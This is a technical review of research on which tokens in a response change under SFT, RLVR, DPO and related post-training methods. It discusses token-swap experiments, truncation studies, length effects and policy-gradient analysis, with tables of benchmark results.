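The training data can explain the Qwen result, while the measure and the base model cannot. The SFT model learned to imitate another model's reasoning, while the DAPO model learned from responses it had written itself. A model's own text is already probable under that model, so training on it may need few changes. To separate the effect of the method from that of the data, researchers could run SFT on the base model's own correct responses. If the change were then sparse, the source of the text would be a better explanation than the training method.

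*Sparse but Critical* also compares how much SFT and reinforcement learning changed the model's parameters when both used the same number of examples and training steps. The relative change from SFT was 2.4 times as large in Qwen2.5-32B and 6.9 times as large in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This is consistent with SFT's denser changes to tokens, although parameter changes don't show where in a response the tokens change.

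### Swapping tokens in both directions

The team swapped tokens between the base model and the RLVR model in both directions to test whether the changed tokens produce the higher accuracy. In the forward swap, the base model generates the response, and the RLVR model supplies the next token wherever the divergence between the two exceeds a threshold. The reverse swap exchanges the models' roles. To measure the effect of a given number of swaps, the team stopped swapping after that number, let the generating model finish the response alone, up to a total of 8,000 tokens, and graded the answer.

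In both directions, the second model often samples the same token that the first would have written. In the forward test of SimpleRL on AIME 2024, for example, the RLVR model supplied 75 tokens per response, but only 38 of them changed the text. The table counts only the swaps that changed the text and shows how many were needed to recover or remove the accuracy gain.

| Test | Direction | Swaps per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
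|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Forward | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Reverse | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Forward | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Reverse | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Forward | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Reverse | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
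| AIME 2025, DAPO | Forward | 230 | 6.5% | 5.0% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Reverse | 181 | 9.9% | 32.0% | under 4.5% |

In every case, changing about 10 per cent of the tokens was enough to recover or remove the whole gain. This is the best evidence that scattered tokens matter, because it directly tests their effect on answers, both by recovering the gain and by removing it. For DAPO, though, the share is small only because the responses are long, and changing 280 tokens still means changing many decisions.

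Accuracy also rose or fell smoothly as the number of swaps increased, with no single token causing a sudden change. The first few swaps had a measurable effect, and later ones added to it.

The results for the two base models rest on different definitions of a decisive token. The Qwen Pilot Team used thresholds from 0.03 to 0.1 for Qwen2.5-32B, depending on the test, but 0.002 for the forward swap with Mistral-Small-24B. The lower threshold lets the RLVR model intervene even where it barely differs from the base model.

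The small differences below the threshold could in principle add up. If the threshold applies to KL divergence, the team prove a limit on how far the mixed text can be from the RLVR model's own:

$$\text{KL}(P_{\text{mix}}\,\|\,P_{\text{RL}}) \le \varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}[N_0]$$

Here $P_{\text{mix}}$ and $P_{\text{RL}}$ are the distributions over whole responses from the forward swap and from the RLVR model alone, $\varepsilon$ is the threshold, and $N_0$ is the number of positions where the RLVR model did not intervene. With a threshold of 0.03 and 900 such positions, the limit is 27 nats, large enough for the two distributions to be almost entirely different. The true figure is probably far lower, because most positions are well below the threshold, but the formula alone doesn't guarantee that the unswapped differences are harmless. They hardly affect accuracy in the graded answers, but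 they could still affect style or length.

The swaps also seem to increase disagreement between the two models. On SimpleRL's own AIME 2024 responses, fewer than 2 per cent of positions had a divergence noticeably above zero. In the reverse test on the same problems, base-model tokens were swapped in at 8.3 per cent of positions. A likely reason is that each base-model token leads into text that the RLVR model would not normally write, where the two models differ more often. If so, earlier swaps caused some of the later ones counted in the table.

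If a few tokens account for the improvement, concentrating training on them might work better. The team tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adjusting each token's advantage by up to 15 per cent according to how much recent updates had changed the model's prediction there. Giving more weight to tokens whose predictions were changing quickly raised average accuracy on three contests from 42.5 to 45.1 per cent. Giving them less weight also raised it, to 44.9 per cent. Since both adjustments helped about equally, the experiment doesn't show that training should focus on the tokens whose predictions change most.

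### Choosing by disagreement or by position

When the number of swaps is limited, they always fall on the earliest positions above the threshold, so the Qwen team's results mix the effect of disagreement with the effect of coming early. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*.

In their main experiment, a very small base model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, wrote solutions to mathematics problems. A larger reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, supplied single tokens only where the disagreement between the two models was high compared with a set of calibration problems and well above its average over the preceding tokens. The researchers compared this rule with replacing tokens at random positions and with replacing the first quarter of the response. Both of these simpler rules used many more tokens from the larger model.

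| Tokens from the larger model | Share of response | Accuracy | Solved at least once in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| Random positions | 25% | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| First part of the response | 25% | 25.7% | 58.4% |
| Highest disagreement | about 4% | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| Highest disagreement | about 13% | 52.4% | 80.0% |

Averaged over six sets of problems, replacing 4 per cent of the tokens, chosen by disagreement, did better than replacing the entire first quarter. Replacing the first quarter did about as well as replacing a random quarter. If the start of a response were decisive in itself, replacing all of it should have done much better than replacing the same number of scattered tokens.

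Position still matters, however, because the 1 per cent of tokens with the highest disagreement were most common about 5 per cent of the way through a response. By 20 per cent of the way through, they were hardly more common than an even spread would predict. So the rule often intervened early, but at selected tokens. It could also intervene later, whereas the small model wrote the last three quarters alone when help covered only the beginning.

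A late intervention can help, as in one question about the goals in a football match. On its own, the small base model misread an ambiguous clause, gave a wrong total, started again and eventually repeated the same solution endlessly. When the larger model supplied tokens such as "Hmm" and "Wait" at that clause, the small model did most of the arithmetic itself and reached the correct total of 16.

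Words that signal planning made up 1.9 per cent of the classified tokens in the base model's responses but 33.3 per cent of those that the larger model supplied. Shen and colleagues conclude that base models mainly fail at planning decisions, where they are also uncertain.

The link with uncertainty comes partly from the researchers' measure, cross-entropy, which equals the base model's own entropy plus the KL divergence from the larger model. If two identical models were unsure of the next token, their KL divergence would be zero but the cross-entropy would be high. The researchers also tested the intervention with KL divergence as the measure.

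A bigger limitation is that the larger model is not a trained version of the smaller one. The base model outperformed its own post-trained version, which was 43.4 per cent accurate, when the larger model supplied 13 per cent of its tokens. The larger model must therefore be contributing ability that post-training did not give the smaller one. The experiment shows which tokens are worth correcting, which is only indirect evidence of which tokens training changes.

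Shen and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a pair that comes closer to a before-and-after comparison because DeepSeek made the second model from a Llama base model by SFT on reasoning text. It took about 20 per cent of the tokens to recover 91 per cent of the gap in problems solved at least once, a much larger share of tokens than in the Qwen team's RLVR tests. The rules and scores differ, but the result is consistent with SFT changing more tokens than RLVR does.

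### How much one correction is worth

The disagreement rule selects tokens that are useful on average. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked how much the correction at each token contributes and whether its position matters. On-policy distillation trains a small "student" model on its own responses, using a larger "teacher" model's prediction at every token as the target. The researchers first measured how useful the teacher's corrections were before any such training, with Qwen3-1.7B as the student and Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the teacher.

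The teacher's and student's most likely next tokens differed at 13.9 per cent of positions. The researchers chose ten problems that the teacher solved in all four attempts and the student in none. At each of nearly 6,000 positions in the student's failed responses where the two models differed, they replaced the student's token with the teacher's and let the student continue. As a control, they also had the student generate a new continuation from the same position without the teacher's token.

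One correction raised the success rate from 9.9 to 11.3 per cent. This is the average gain by position, in percentage points, measured against the student's unaided attempts:

| Part of the response | Gain from one correction |
|---|---|
| First fifth | 0.74 |
| Second fifth | 0.58 |
| Third fifth | 2.63 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.05 |
| Last fifth | 2.56 |

Early corrections showed no sign of an advantage. The researchers tested each fifth against the rest, once averaging over responses and once averaging over problems, and no fifth differed reliably on both tests. They used only ten problems, all chosen because the student had failed them, so they could have missed a moderate effect of position, but they should have been able to tell if the opening decided most outcomes.

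Later points were harder to recover from, with or without the teacher, because the student had already made more mistakes. Without the control, early corrections would look better because early points are easier to recover from anyway.

On 200 randomly chosen problems, the researchers then corrected many tokens in each response. Accuracy rose from 28.4 per cent with no corrections to 74.5 per cent with about 408 corrections per response, close to the teacher's 76.9 per cent. They also stopped the corrections a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and let the student finish. The gain was roughly proportional to the number of corrections made, which again suggests that late corrections helped about as much as early ones.

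Accuracy depended considerably on which tokens were corrected. With about 25 corrections per response, accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher when the corrections were at points of high KL divergence than at random points of disagreement. Four corrections per response at tokens to which the teacher assigned almost no probability raised accuracy to 38.4 per cent, while eleven random corrections raised it to 32.9 per cent.

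Two results suggest that the gains don't come from just a few decisive tokens. The gains kept accumulating until the teacher had corrected about 90 per cent of the disagreements. Also, none of the token properties the researchers measured reliably predicted whether a given correction would help. The best predictor scored 0.554, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Correcting high-divergence tokens is more useful on the whole, but high divergence doesn't show which individual correction will fix a response.

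Li and colleagues also tested correcting the student only where the teacher preferred a word such as "wait" or "actually". The student then wrote longer responses with more of these words, but its accuracy was not reliably better than with random corrections. Shen and colleagues had found many planning words among the most useful interventions. The two results are compatible if such words often appear where an important decision is due but do not themselves improve the answer.

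### Outlier tokens in DPO

All these swap experiments use mathematics problems and models trained to reason. The closest evidence for DPO comes from measuring how training changes the probability of the responses in a preference dataset.

In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) studied why DPO often makes even the preferred responses less probable. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback and calculated the log-ratio of every token in the dataset's responses (the natural log of its probability after training divided by its probability before). Most log-ratios were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each response was most often around −10, which means that token became about 22,000 times less probable.

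The lowest of several hundred values is always fairly extreme, but not this extreme. If the log-ratios followed a bell curve with 99 per cent of them between −2.5 and 2.5, the lowest in a 300-token response would typically be about −2.8. The outliers are therefore a separate phenomenon, not just the low end of a general decline.

One such token can make up most of the total. Suppose 299 tokens in a response have an average log-ratio of −0.02 and one has −10. The total is about −16, and that one token accounts for more than 60 per cent of it. Im and colleagues conclude that a small set of outliers causes much of the fall in probability, and that this explains how DPO can improve a model's answers while making good examples less probable.

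They tested the idea by adding a penalty to the DPO loss:

$$\lambda \left( \log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)^2$$

The bars mark probabilities adjusted for response length, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the two responses together are as probable as they were before training. With the penalty, the extreme values moved much closer to zero, the log-ratios of ordinary tokens barely changed, and the preferred responses kept roughly their original probability. This supports the claim that the outliers caused the fall in probability. The new version also adjusts the DPO loss itself for length, which may explain some of the difference.

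A token can be an outlier in log-ratio without being decisive in the sense used in the swap experiments. If the reference model gave a token a probability of 0.01 and DPO made it 22,000 times less probable, the model's output at that position would hardly change, because the token was already rare there. The Jensen-Shannon divergence would be only about 0.003. If the token started at 0.9, the same log-ratio would mean that the model almost never produced what had been its most likely token. Counting the outliers of each kind would show whether they affect what the model writes.

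A minimum also doesn't show where in the response it occurs. Liu and colleagues found that the stopping token lost the most probability in their Mistral models, so some outliers may be at the end of the response. Others could be at the first word where the model's preferred answer differs from the dataset's.

### Training only on uncertain tokens

Another approach is to leave most tokens out of preference training and see whether it still works. In *ConfPO*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) started from SimPO, the preference method that uses length-adjusted probabilities and no reference model. They measured the gradient of each token in preferred and rejected responses. Most gradients were small, but a minority of tokens had very large ones. As a group, tokens with below-average probability for their response had larger gradients than the rest throughout training.

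ConfPO trains only on the tokens whose probability is below the average for the response. Suppose a ten-token response has seven tokens with a probability of 0.99 and three with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.05. The average is 0.75, so ConfPO trains only on the three less likely tokens. It repeats this selection as the model changes, which takes no extra compute because training already calculates the probabilities.

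In one of the paper's examples, the task is to put five numbers in descending order and give the first number in the new list. The rejected response gets both wrong. The selected tokens include the first digit of "22" but not the second, which is easy to predict from the first. The selection rule doesn't depend on position, and here it also selects the wrong final answer, "1", at the end of the response.

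ConfPO outperformed methods that train on every token, across several models and two benchmarks of chat quality, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Preference training apparently doesn't need a direct signal from most tokens. This finding is more relevant to chat assistants than the mathematics results, because the benchmarks use open-ended requests.

The result from Yoon and colleagues' method is weaker evidence about where the trained model changes. Training on uncertain tokens alters parameters that the model also uses for every other token, so the omitted tokens may change as well. A token can also be improbable for reasons unrelated to its importance, such as being an unusual name or one of several equally good synonyms. The method may also affect stopping by accident, because it leaves the stopping token out of training on a response when the model gives that token an above-average probability.

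### From mathematics to preference training

The case for scattered change is good for RLVR on mathematics. Several differences make it unsafe to assume the same for PPO and DPO.

A single bad step can make a mathematics answer wrong, but the qualities people reward in a chat answer, such as a friendly tone or the right amount of detail, may depend on many tokens at once. Swapping ten tokens might therefore fix a calculation without making a cold answer friendlier. Researchers could test this by running the same swaps on chat models and comparing win rates or refusals instead of accuracy. The procedure requires only two models with the same vocabulary.

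The number of tokens that change may depend more on the source of the training text than on the method. RLVR and PPO both train on responses from the current model, so PPO might change few tokens, as RLVR does. DPO, like SFT, often trains on responses that other models wrote, so it could change more tokens. But DPO usually starts from an SFT model that already produces similar text, and its loss limits how far training moves it from that model. These are predictions from how the methods work, and the available measurements aren't enough to show which are right.

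The two descriptions are also harder to tell apart in short answers, where a change in the opening and a change in a few decisive tokens may be the same thing. If four per cent of tokens change, a 1,000-token solution has 40 changed tokens, which can't all be in the first sentence, but a 100-token chat answer has only four, which could all be in "Sure, here is".

No study seems to have trained SFT, PPO and DPO models from one checkpoint and compared them position by position. The closest work compares SFT with RLVR, or compares all three methods using averages over whole responses. Ivison and colleagues' DPO and PPO models would be a good starting point, since they share an SFT checkpoint and a preference dataset. Researchers could run each model on the others' responses and measure the divergence at every token and the stopping probability, which would show whether the two methods change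 the same parts of a response.

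## Where the preference signal lies in the training data

In each pair of responses in a preference dataset, a reader could tell at some point which one raters preferred, but training doesn't necessarily change the model most at that point. Suppose the preferred responses all end with a worked example and the rejected ones don't. Only the endings differ, but a model trained on these pairs might learn to announce the example in its first sentence. Or suppose only the preferred responses open with a heading, and the model already opens that way. A reader could then identify the preferred response from its opening, but training has little to change there.

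Several researchers argue that the signal in preference data comes early in each response. Their main evidence is that training still works when they cut off the later part.

### Training on part of each response

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) kept only the first 50, 40, 33 or 25 per cent of each response. They trained reward models on the shortened pairs, starting from Google's Gemma 2B chat model, and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

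| Training data | Full responses | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| SHP (written by people) | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |

Reward models trained on only the first half of each response matched or nearly matched the full-data score, and with the RLHFlow data they exceeded it. That improvement came almost entirely from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 59.8 to 83.7 per cent. When the Skywork responses were cut to their first 40 per cent, accuracy on reasoning also rose, from 70.4 to 81.0 per cent, but accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7 to 70.4 per cent. An early signal would explain why the later text is unnecessary, but not why removing it helps. Something in the later text, possibly a length cue, must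 have misled the reward models.

The SHP dataset tested whether the early signal found in the other three datasets exists only in machine-written text. It might, because language models write from left to right, so a poor opening could spoil everything after it. In SHP, people wrote the responses and chose between them. Truncating these responses to a quarter of their length still lowered performance by only three points, so machine generation does not explain the early signal.

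The researchers also trained separate reward models for four qualities in UltraFeedback, such as helpfulness and honesty. The results show early concentration only if accuracy rises faster than it would with evenly spread evidence. If every part of a response supplied equal, independent evidence, accuracy after reading a share $f$ of the response would be roughly $\Phi(1.175\sqrt{f})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and 1.175 is chosen to match the accuracy on full responses.

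| Share of response kept | 100% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models, average accuracy | 88.0 | 88.3 | 87.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 70.5 |
| Evenly spread, independent evidence | 88.0 | 79.7 | 77.1 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 64.5 |

The reward models beat this yardstick at every cut. This comparison assumes that the researchers also shortened the test responses, which is unclear from the paper. Either the evidence is concentrated early, or the later text mostly repeats evidence already in the opening. Repetition is quite likely in UltraFeedback because its responses come from different language models. If a stronger model wrote the preferred response, its style may be as recognisable in the last sentence as in the first. A reward model trained only on the second halves might then do as well as one trained only on the openings.

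Qi, Qiu and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Skywork. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 21.5 per cent before training and 24.9 after training on full responses. Training on shortened responses gave 25.2 per cent at half length, 24.9 at 40 per cent, 23.5 at a third and 21.1 at a quarter. The differences between the first three are too small to be meaningful, since win rates in this range have a standard error of about 1.5 points on the benchmark's 805 questions. Training on a quarter of each response produced no gain. A quarter of a 400-token response is still 100 tokens, so this result is evidence against a signal confined to opening phrases.

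### Where the DPO model differs, and where that matters

Qi, Qiu and colleagues also compared a Llama 3 SFT model with the same model after several rounds of DPO, which isolates the effect of preference training. The per-token KL divergence between the two was highest near the start of the response, at roughly 0.35 nats, and fell as the response went on.

In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same decline when they compared three instruction-tuned models with their DPO versions. DPO therefore seems to change the opening most, at least per token. The models also assigned higher probabilities to later tokens, up to 0.9, which may explain part of the decline.

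Qi, Qiu and colleagues then ran two decoding experiments, which change how the text is generated and involve no further training. In one, the DPO model wrote the first $t$ tokens and the SFT model wrote the rest. The other was a token swap, with the DPO model supplying a token wherever the KL divergence between the two exceeded a threshold. The baseline blended the two models at every token, in proportion to

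$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{a}$$

where $a = 0$ gives the SFT model and $a = 1$ the DPO model. Both methods earned a higher score from a reward model than blending did for the same total KL divergence from the SFT model.

The researchers take this to confirm that the reward signal in preference data comes early in the response. But the experiments only show where a trained model's choices improve the response, and the responses in its training data may differ in other places. The threshold method also doesn't depend on position, so its success is consistent with changes scattered through the response as well as early ones. An experiment in which the DPO model wrote only the later part would show how much the opening matters by comparison.

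### What truncation removes besides late text

Cutting responses also changes how much a model learns about length. Halving a 400-token preferred response and a 200-token rejected one shrinks the gap between them from 200 tokens to 100. In the earlier example of a four-paragraph preferred response and a two-paragraph rejected one, halving both would weaken the push against stopping from −1.2 to −0.6. A length-controlled score could improve for that reason alone, even if the discarded text contained a lot of useful signal.

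Most shortened responses also lose their stopping token, so training on them doesn't directly teach the model when to stop. If the training software adds a stopping token at the cut, it trains the model to stop mid-thought.

Cutting tokens from the responses also weakens the KL constraint in effect. DPO training widens the difference between the two responses' total log-ratios until it is large compared with $1/\beta$. With fewer tokens in each total, each token's log-ratio has to change more, much as if $\beta$ were lower. Since Liu and colleagues found that lowering $\beta$ can itself raise AlpacaEval scores, a fair test would tune $\beta$ separately for each cut.

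### Cutting both responses to the same length

In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose POET, which cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one. Applied to DPO, POET is the same calculation as LD-DPO with $\alpha = 0$.

Their justification builds on the formula for DPO's implicit reward. Summed over the first $k$ tokens, it becomes

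$$\beta \sum_{t \le k} \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = \sum_{t \le k} r_t + V^*(x, y_{\le k}) - V^*(x)$$

The score of a shortened response therefore already includes how promising it is, $V^*(x, y_{\le k})$, and the last term cancels because it is the same for both responses. Training on openings of equal length would produce the same ideal model as training on full responses if the labels reflected which *opening* was more promising. Preference datasets have no such labels, so POET uses the labels of the full responses.

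To test whether labels borrowed from full responses are accurate for shortened ones, Xiao and colleagues cut 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs at various positions, had two models write several endings for each opening, and scored the results with a reward model. Even very short openings from preferred responses led to higher-scoring answers than those from rejected responses. The gap grew with the length of the opening, then levelled off. This is more direct evidence of an early signal than training on shortened data, because it measures what each opening leads to. Some levelling off is inevitable because moving the cut has no effect once it is past the end of a response.

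In three training setups, the original ranking still held in 91.4 to 98.5 per cent of pairs after POET truncated the responses. POET can hurt performance when fewer rankings hold. In one SimPO experiment where 93.8 per cent held, it lowered the AlpacaEval score by 2.8 points, while in two others where at least 98.5 per cent held, it raised the score. Xiao and colleagues expect POET to be unsuitable for tasks such as mathematics, where the last few tokens may decide which answer is right.

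### Equal length or early tokens?

Two other methods help to separate length from position. SamPO, from *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), equalises length by counting only a random selection of the longer response's tokens. Shao and colleagues' method, D2PO, keeps every token but gives later ones less weight:

$$s_\gamma(y) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

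At the recommended $\gamma = 0.98$, half of the total weight falls on about the first 34 tokens, and a token at position 200 has a weight below 0.02.

Xiao and colleagues compared all three methods on Mistral 7B, using length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The SFT model they started from scored 5.3.

| Method | With DPO | Change in response length | With SimPO | Change in response length |
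|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 12.9 | – | 20.0 | – |
| SamPO | 22.4 | −16% | 19.6 | +1% |
| D2PO | 15.1 | +23% | 12.5 | −37% |
| POET | 24.7 | −11% | 24.2 | +9% |

POET improved DPO by 11.8 points. SamPO, which favours no position, improved it by 9.5, and D2PO, which favours early tokens most strongly, improved it by only 2.2. Most of POET's benefit with DPO therefore probably comes from equalising length. SimPO already adjusts for length, and adding SamPO to it made almost no difference, but adding POET still gained 4.2 points while making responses longer. This suggests that the opening of the longer response is more useful for training than a random sample of its tokens.

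Xiao and colleagues also cut the responses further, either in proportion to their own length, as Qi, Qiu and colleagues had done, or after first making them equal:

| Method | Starting lengths | 25% kept | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Own | 14.1 | 17.2 | 16.2 | 12.9 |
| DPO | Equal | 23.5 | 24.9 | 26.7 | 24.7 |
| SimPO | Own | 12.5 | 17.0 | 11.9 | 20.0 |
| SimPO | Equal | 19.9 | 26.1 | 24.5 | 24.2 |

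Equalising lengths raised the score in every column by 4 to 13 points. With equal lengths, DPO lost only 1.2 points when trained on the first quarter. This is better evidence than the original truncation results that early text is sufficient, because length differences can't explain it. The table doesn't show whether early text is also necessary.

A method that compares responses at equal length can still discourage stopping. POET keeps the shorter response's stopping token and discards the longer one's. In the example with four and two paragraphs of equal size, the push on the stopping token's score is −1, compared with −1.2 for ordinary DPO. SamPO keeps half of the longer response's tokens on average, which gives −0.5. This order matches the lengths in the Mistral experiment, where DPO's answers were longest, then POET's, then SamPO's. The exception is D2PO, which gives very little weight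 to any point where a response might stop, yet produced the longest answers along with DPO. Something other than the direct signal on stopping must have lengthened D2PO's answers.

Shao and colleagues' own experiments favour early tokens more clearly. They used responses that each model had written itself, ranked by a reward model:

| Starting model | Before | DPO | SamPO | D2PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
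| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.1 | 47.6 | 47.2 | 53.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 47.2 | 53.4 | 55.2 | 59.7 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B Instruct | 47.7 | 53.3 | 53.0 | 62.1 |

Here SamPO hardly improved on DPO, while D2PO gained 6 to 9 points. This may conflict with the Mistral 7B result because Xiao and colleagues started that run from a much weaker model and used responses written by other models. D2PO's gain is also not purely an effect of position, because its weights nearly equalise length. They add up to at most 50, so a 200-token response counts as about 49 tokens and a 400-token one as about 50. Shao and colleagues used the same $\beta$ of 0.1 for DPO and D2PO, so the smaller totals may also have loosened the KL constraint.

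A simple cut that kept the same opening fraction of each response scored 54.7 on Gemma, 5 points below D2PO and barely above DPO. Like Xiao and colleagues' results, this suggests that a proportional cut misses much of the benefit because it preserves the ratio between the two responses' lengths.

Shao and colleagues also tried giving later tokens more weight, with $\gamma$ slightly above 1, and this performed worse than DPO. They conclude that early tokens are crucial. But at $\gamma = 1.02$, token 500 has about 20,000 times the weight of the first, so the last words of long responses outweigh everything else. A fairer test would count back from the end of each response, giving the last token a weight of 1 and earlier tokens progressively less.

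An early signal is most plausible in safety training, because a refusal and a harmful answer usually differ from the first words. After training on a safety dataset, Mistral 7B gave safe responses to 45.2 per cent of harmful requests with DPO and 82.1 per cent with POET. Length could still contribute to this gap, since refusals are often short, and comparing POET with SamPO would show how much.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

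Researchers could compute the loss on the same number of tokens, $k$, from every response and vary only whether they use the first $k$, a random $k$ or the last $k$. The model would still receive the whole response as input. Leaving the stopping token out of every version and tuning $\beta$ for each would remove the remaining confounds.

If training on the first $k$ tokens produced the best model, the useful signal would be early. If all three versions did equally well, the signal would be repeated throughout the response, and the benefits of truncation would have to come from length or from a looser constraint. The comparison of POET with SamPO covers part of this design, but distinguishing an early signal from a repeated one requires training on the last $k$ tokens. For reward models, an easier check is to use only pairs whose responses are already the same length, so that a proportional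 cut removes no length difference.

The same models could also show whether the signal's position in the training data determines where a model's responses change. If a model trained only on the last $k$ tokens still diverged most from its reference model at the start of its responses, early divergence would not be evidence of an early signal in the data.

### Locating the signal by word frequency

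Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, sort tokens by how common they are, regardless of their position in the response. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, 69 vocabulary items made up 55.1 per cent of all response tokens and 85.9 per cent of the tokens shared by the two responses in a pair. These items were mostly words such as "the" and "to", punctuation and formatting marks.

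To test whether these tokens reveal which response people preferred, the researchers deleted tokens from the responses and had an existing reward model rank each pair. Its ranking matched the human choice 67.8 per cent of the time on complete responses, 51.7 per cent when only the frequent tokens remained, and 61.4 per cent when only the rarer ones remained. Deleting the same number of tokens at random gave 56.7 per cent. The edited text is ungrammatical and unlike the reward model's usual input, so the absolute figures mean little, but their order suggests that rarer words hold more of the signal.

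Their training method leaves about 50 of the most frequent vocabulary items out of the DPO loss but keeps them in the text the model reads. On AlpacaEval 2, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 49.7 to 52.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 50.4 to 53.1 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The gain depends on how many items are left out. With Llama, leaving out about 25 gave 48.2 per cent and leaving out about 100 gave 42.7 per cent, both worse than ordinary DPO. If frequent tokens were uninformative, leaving out half as many should have helped a little, or at least done no harm.

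Saini and colleagues found no benefit from masking 50 randomly chosen vocabulary items, but this is a weak control. Most items are rare, so 50 random ones cover very few of the positions in a response, while the frequent ones cover more than a third. A better control would mask as many positions as the frequent items cover.

For Qwen2.5, this study's list of masked tokens includes the stopping token and the token for a full stop followed by a blank line, which starts a new paragraph. The method therefore removes much of the direct signal about whether to stop or continue. Masking only those two tokens would show how much of the improvement comes from removing that signal.

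## Why training changes some positions more than others

The tokens that training changes depend on both where the signal falls in a preference dataset and how the training method turns data or rewards into updates. For reinforcement learning, there is an exact account of where the signal falls. SFT and DPO need a different argument, and the published arguments rest on weaker assumptions.

### Reinforcement learning and choices that still matter

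In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) proves that reinforcement learning gives a position no signal, on average, once the outcome is certain. Let $R$ be the reward for a whole response, and let $Q_t$ be the average reward if the model continues from the first $t$ tokens. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\text{Cov}_{y_t}\big(Q_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

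The second term in the covariance is the *score function*, the direction in which to move the parameters to make token $y_t$ more likely. The covariance is taken over the tokens the model might choose at position $t$, so it is zero if those tokens all lead to the same expected reward.

The proof starts from the standard policy-gradient identity, in which the gradient is the average of the reward $R$ times the score function of the whole response. The log-probability of a response is a sum over tokens, so the gradient splits into one term per token. In each term, averaging over everything that could follow the token replaces $R$ with $Q_t$. The token's score function averages to zero over the possible next tokens because their probabilities always add up to 1, so the average of its product with $Q_t$ is the covariance of the two.

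The result is therefore a rewritten form of the ordinary policy gradient. Subtracting the value of the text before the token from $Q_t$ gives the token's average advantage, which PPO's value model is meant to help estimate. Young adds the consequence for position. The paper minimises a harm score instead of maximising a reward, and defines the *harm horizon* as the number of tokens after which the harm is certain, so tokens beyond it contribute nothing to the gradient.

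Individual batches can change a token's probability even when the average change is zero. GRPO gives every token in a refusal the same advantage. Suppose the advantage is positive and, partway through a refusal, the model writes "cannot" 60 per cent of the time and "won't" 40 per cent. Each sampled "cannot" raises the logit of "cannot" (the number from which the model computes its probability) in proportion to 0.4, and each sampled "won't" lowers the same logit in proportion to 0.6. These changes cancel on average, but a small batch leaves some random drift.

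### The same rule with different rewards

For a choice between two options, the gradient on the logit of the first option is

$$\text{(chance of reaching the choice)} \times p(1-p) \times \text{(difference in expected reward)}$$

where $p$ is the probability of that option. The table applies this to three invented rewards.

In the first example, a refusal gets a reward of 1 and any other response gets 0. The first token determines whether the model refuses, which it does with a probability of 0.5. In the second example, the reward is the number of tokens in the response. The model stops after one token with a probability of 0.5. If it continues, it stops after two tokens with a probability of 0.5 and otherwise stops after three. In the third example, an answer gets a reward of 1 only if two reasoning steps are both right, and the model gets each step right with a probability of 0.8.

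| Reward | Choice | Chance of reaching it | $p(1-p)$ | Difference in expected reward | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Refuse, at the first token | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Refusal | Any later wording | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Length | Continue after token one | 1 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| Length | Continue after token two | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Length | Which word to write | – | – | 0 | 0 |
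| Correct answer | First step right | 1 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.128 |
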